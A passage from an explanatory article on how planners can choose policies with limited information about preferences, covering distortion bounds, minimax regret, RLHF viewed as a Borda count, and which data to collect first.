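| No limit on anyone's utilities | No guarantee | Grows in proportion to m |
| Each person's utilities add up to 1 | Grows with m² | Grows with √m |
| Costs are distances | 3 | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Researchers have only recently come close to settling the last figure. Many had expected a lottery to achieve 2, until two groups disproved this in 2021 and 2022. The best known guarantee was 2.753 in 2024. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) improved on an earlier guarantee of 2.5, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) then reached 2.1248.

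Cai and colleagues analyse a simpler rule that illustrates the idea. It is based on a game in which one player draws two options from a lottery, an opponent names a third, and a randomly chosen voter picks her favourite of the three. For some lottery, the voter picks the opponent's option at most a third of the time, whatever the opponent names. The planner finds that lottery and draws the group's choice from it, which guarantees a ratio of at most 7/3.

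Using distances avoids the need to normalize utilities, but only because the model counts a kilometre the same for everyone. This is reasonable when choosing where to build a library, but less so when choosing between medical treatments, where one patient may have far more at stake than another.

### Asking how strongly people care

One extra question can greatly reduce the possible loss. Suppose the planner asks each of the 100 voters whether their preferred policy is worth at least 0.75 to them. The 51 who prefer A say no, so each of them values B at more than 0.25. The 49 who prefer B say yes. B's total is therefore at least 51 × 0.25 + 49 × 0.75 = 49.5, and A's is at most 50.5. The planner can pick B knowing that A is at most about 2% better. Whatever the voters had answered, the planner could have picked a policy knowing that the other's total was at most 1.67 times as large.

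Similar questions help with longer lists. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (2019) describes a procedure that finds the lowest option in a person's ranking that is still worth at least, say, half as much as her favourite. The planner asks about an option in the middle of her list, then moves up or down depending on her answer. With 16 options, this takes about four questions after the one about her favourite. Repeating the procedure for other fractions can keep the distortion below a fixed limit however many options there are, even if people's utilities have different totals.

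The first few questions help most. Shah reports that when there are as many voters as options, asking each person for one exact value can limit distortion to roughly a multiple of the number of options, and asking for two can limit it to roughly a multiple of that number's square root. In the library example, people could say how many times farther one site is than the other. According to Anshelevich and colleagues, this lowers the best guaranteed limit on distortion for two options from 3 to about 1.4.

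These results assume that people answer accurately, without anchoring or exaggeration. The results without normalization also assume that 0.75 means the same thing to everyone.

### Choosing by maximum regret

Charles Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) uses minimax regret, the rule that favoured the optional form for Marta. This rule compares choices by how much welfare each could lose, rather than by the ratio between totals. In the paper, a planner knows how well off people are under the current policy, because they are living with it, and sees how they vote on a proposal. Everyone has to vote, and utilities lie on a common scale from 0 to 1.

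Suppose a town's current bus timetable is worth 0.4 to everyone, and 45% vote for a new one. These people value the new timetable at between 0.4 and 1, and the other 55% value it at between 0 and 0.4. Its average value is therefore between

0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 and 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.67

The town could lose up to 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27 by keeping the old timetable and up to 0.40 − 0.18 = 0.22 by switching. Minimax regret therefore selects switching, although most people voted against it.

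Manski proves that the rule adopts a proposal whenever its share of the vote exceeds the average welfare under the current policy, here 0.4, so a change needs less support when current welfare is lower. Maximin would always keep the current policy, because the proposal might be worse whatever the vote. The votes can't show which policy is better, since the range of possible welfare under the proposal always includes the current level.

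The rule also gives the right answer in the first example. If A is the current policy and the planner has measured its average welfare as 0.255, the 49% who vote for B are more than enough for the rule to choose B. This calculation does not require each person's utilities to add up to 1, but the planner has to measure welfare on a scale that is comparable between people.

In the 2026 paper on partial identification, Manski applies the same reasoning when the planner has only a range for each policy. Suppose the average benefit of a classroom training course is between 0.4 and 0.6, and that of an apprenticeship is between 0.3 and 0.9:

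| | Lowest benefit | Highest benefit | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom course | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Apprenticeship | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 |

Maximin picks the course and minimax regret picks the apprenticeship. If the planner can split the trainees between the two, maximum regret is lowest when 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5%, of them go to apprenticeships. If apprenticeships turn out to be better by 0.5, the 37.5% of trainees on the course each lose 0.5, which averages about 0.19 across all trainees. The average loss is the same if the course turns out to be better by 0.3. Some decisions, such as where a town puts a bridge, can't be split this way, and some people may object to treating similar trainees differently.

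### Training AI on pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers face the same problem when they learn from users who disagree. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit one score per response to all the comparisons, then train the chatbot to give high-scoring responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank responses by Borda count, that is, by how often each response wins, averaged over all the responses it could face.

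In one example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so it learns to leave the grants out. This slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

A Borda count can also overrule a majority that is right. Here is an invented case with three responses:

| Response | Value to 60% of users | Value to 40% of users | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
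|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 60% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 70% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to each of the others. But B wins more comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to C, so the chatbot learns to give B. If the developers had left C out, the chatbot would have learned to give A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the highest average value. They suggest estimating a range of scores for each response, which at least shows where people disagree. They tested this on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, the harmful response got the higher standard score 25% of the time. Judging each response more cautiously, by the low end of its range, reduced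 this to 13%.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility such methods can lose. They assume that people choose according to the noisy formula used earlier for tea and coffee, where b measures how reliably someone picks what she wants. If utilities run from 0 to 1 and each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

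(b/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵇ)/(1 − e⁻ᵇ)

This is 1.08 when b is 1, 2.5 when b is 5, and 5 when b is 10. More reliable choices make the problem worse because the frequency of errors indicates how strong a preference is. When b is 1, people choose the better response 62% of the time if it is better by 0.5, and 73% of the time if it is better by 1. When b is 10, both figures are above 99%, so the comparisons hardly distinguish a moderate preference from a strong one.

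Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a lottery over responses that no other lottery beats in comparisons, achieves the best possible guarantee. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice the figure in the formula, however many options there are. Noise therefore removes the unlimited losses described earlier. But developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with b, and can be unlimited if the two responses in a pair are not selected independently.

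Developers can also give different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to every group in a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which gives everyone the same lottery. Knowing someone's group helps most when its members like the same things.

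### Which data to buy first

A planner can rank possible studies by how far each would reduce the maximum regret. Choosing apprenticeships now could lose up to 0.3. A study that measured the classroom course exactly might find a benefit of 0.6, in which case the maximum regret would still be 0.3. A study that measured apprenticeships exactly would leave a maximum regret of at most 0.1, with the worst case being a benefit of 0.5. If the two studies cost the same, the planner should therefore start with apprenticeships.

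More data of the same kind may not help. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people answer a survey, and they value a policy at 0.7 on average. The other 400 could value it at anything from 0 to 1, so the overall average is between 0.42 and 0.82. Inviting another 9,000 people would not narrow this range if 40% of them also did not answer. Getting answers from half of the original 400 non-respondents would halve the range. The planner could instead assume that non-respondents are like respondents and report 0.7, but Manski warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible.

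The usefulness of a new source also depends on how it combines with existing ones. In Manski's example, data from three doctors put patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three doctors' patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The third range is the widest, but it raises the lower limit from 0.4 to 0.5.

For a vote between a current policy and a proposal, the best information to collect first is usually a measure of welfare under the current policy, since people are already experiencing it and a random sample is enough. The planner should then check whether the votes are informed. In the bus example, suppose up to one voter in ten would switch sides after reading a neutral briefing. Informed support for the new timetable could then be from 35% to 55%, and the decision changes at 40%. Briefing a random sample of voters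 and asking them again would narrow that range.

If the decision is still unclear, the planner is likely to learn more for the same effort by asking how strongly people hold their preferences than by collecting more votes. The planner does not need to ask everyone. In a city where 51,000 people prefer A and 49,000 prefer B, asking a few hundred from each side whether their favourite is worth at least 0.75 would give almost as much information as asking all 100,000.

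Chatbot developers who can collect only a limited number of comparisons should choose the pairs carefully. Brodkey and colleagues compare picking pairs at random with picking pairs that always include a response the current system is likely to give. With 20 responses, their guarantee requires about a tenth as many comparisons under the second method. Asking each user for several comparisons could also help, but only if developers use them to estimate how strongly that user feels. If they pool all the answers into one Borda count, the extra comparisons will mostly give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.
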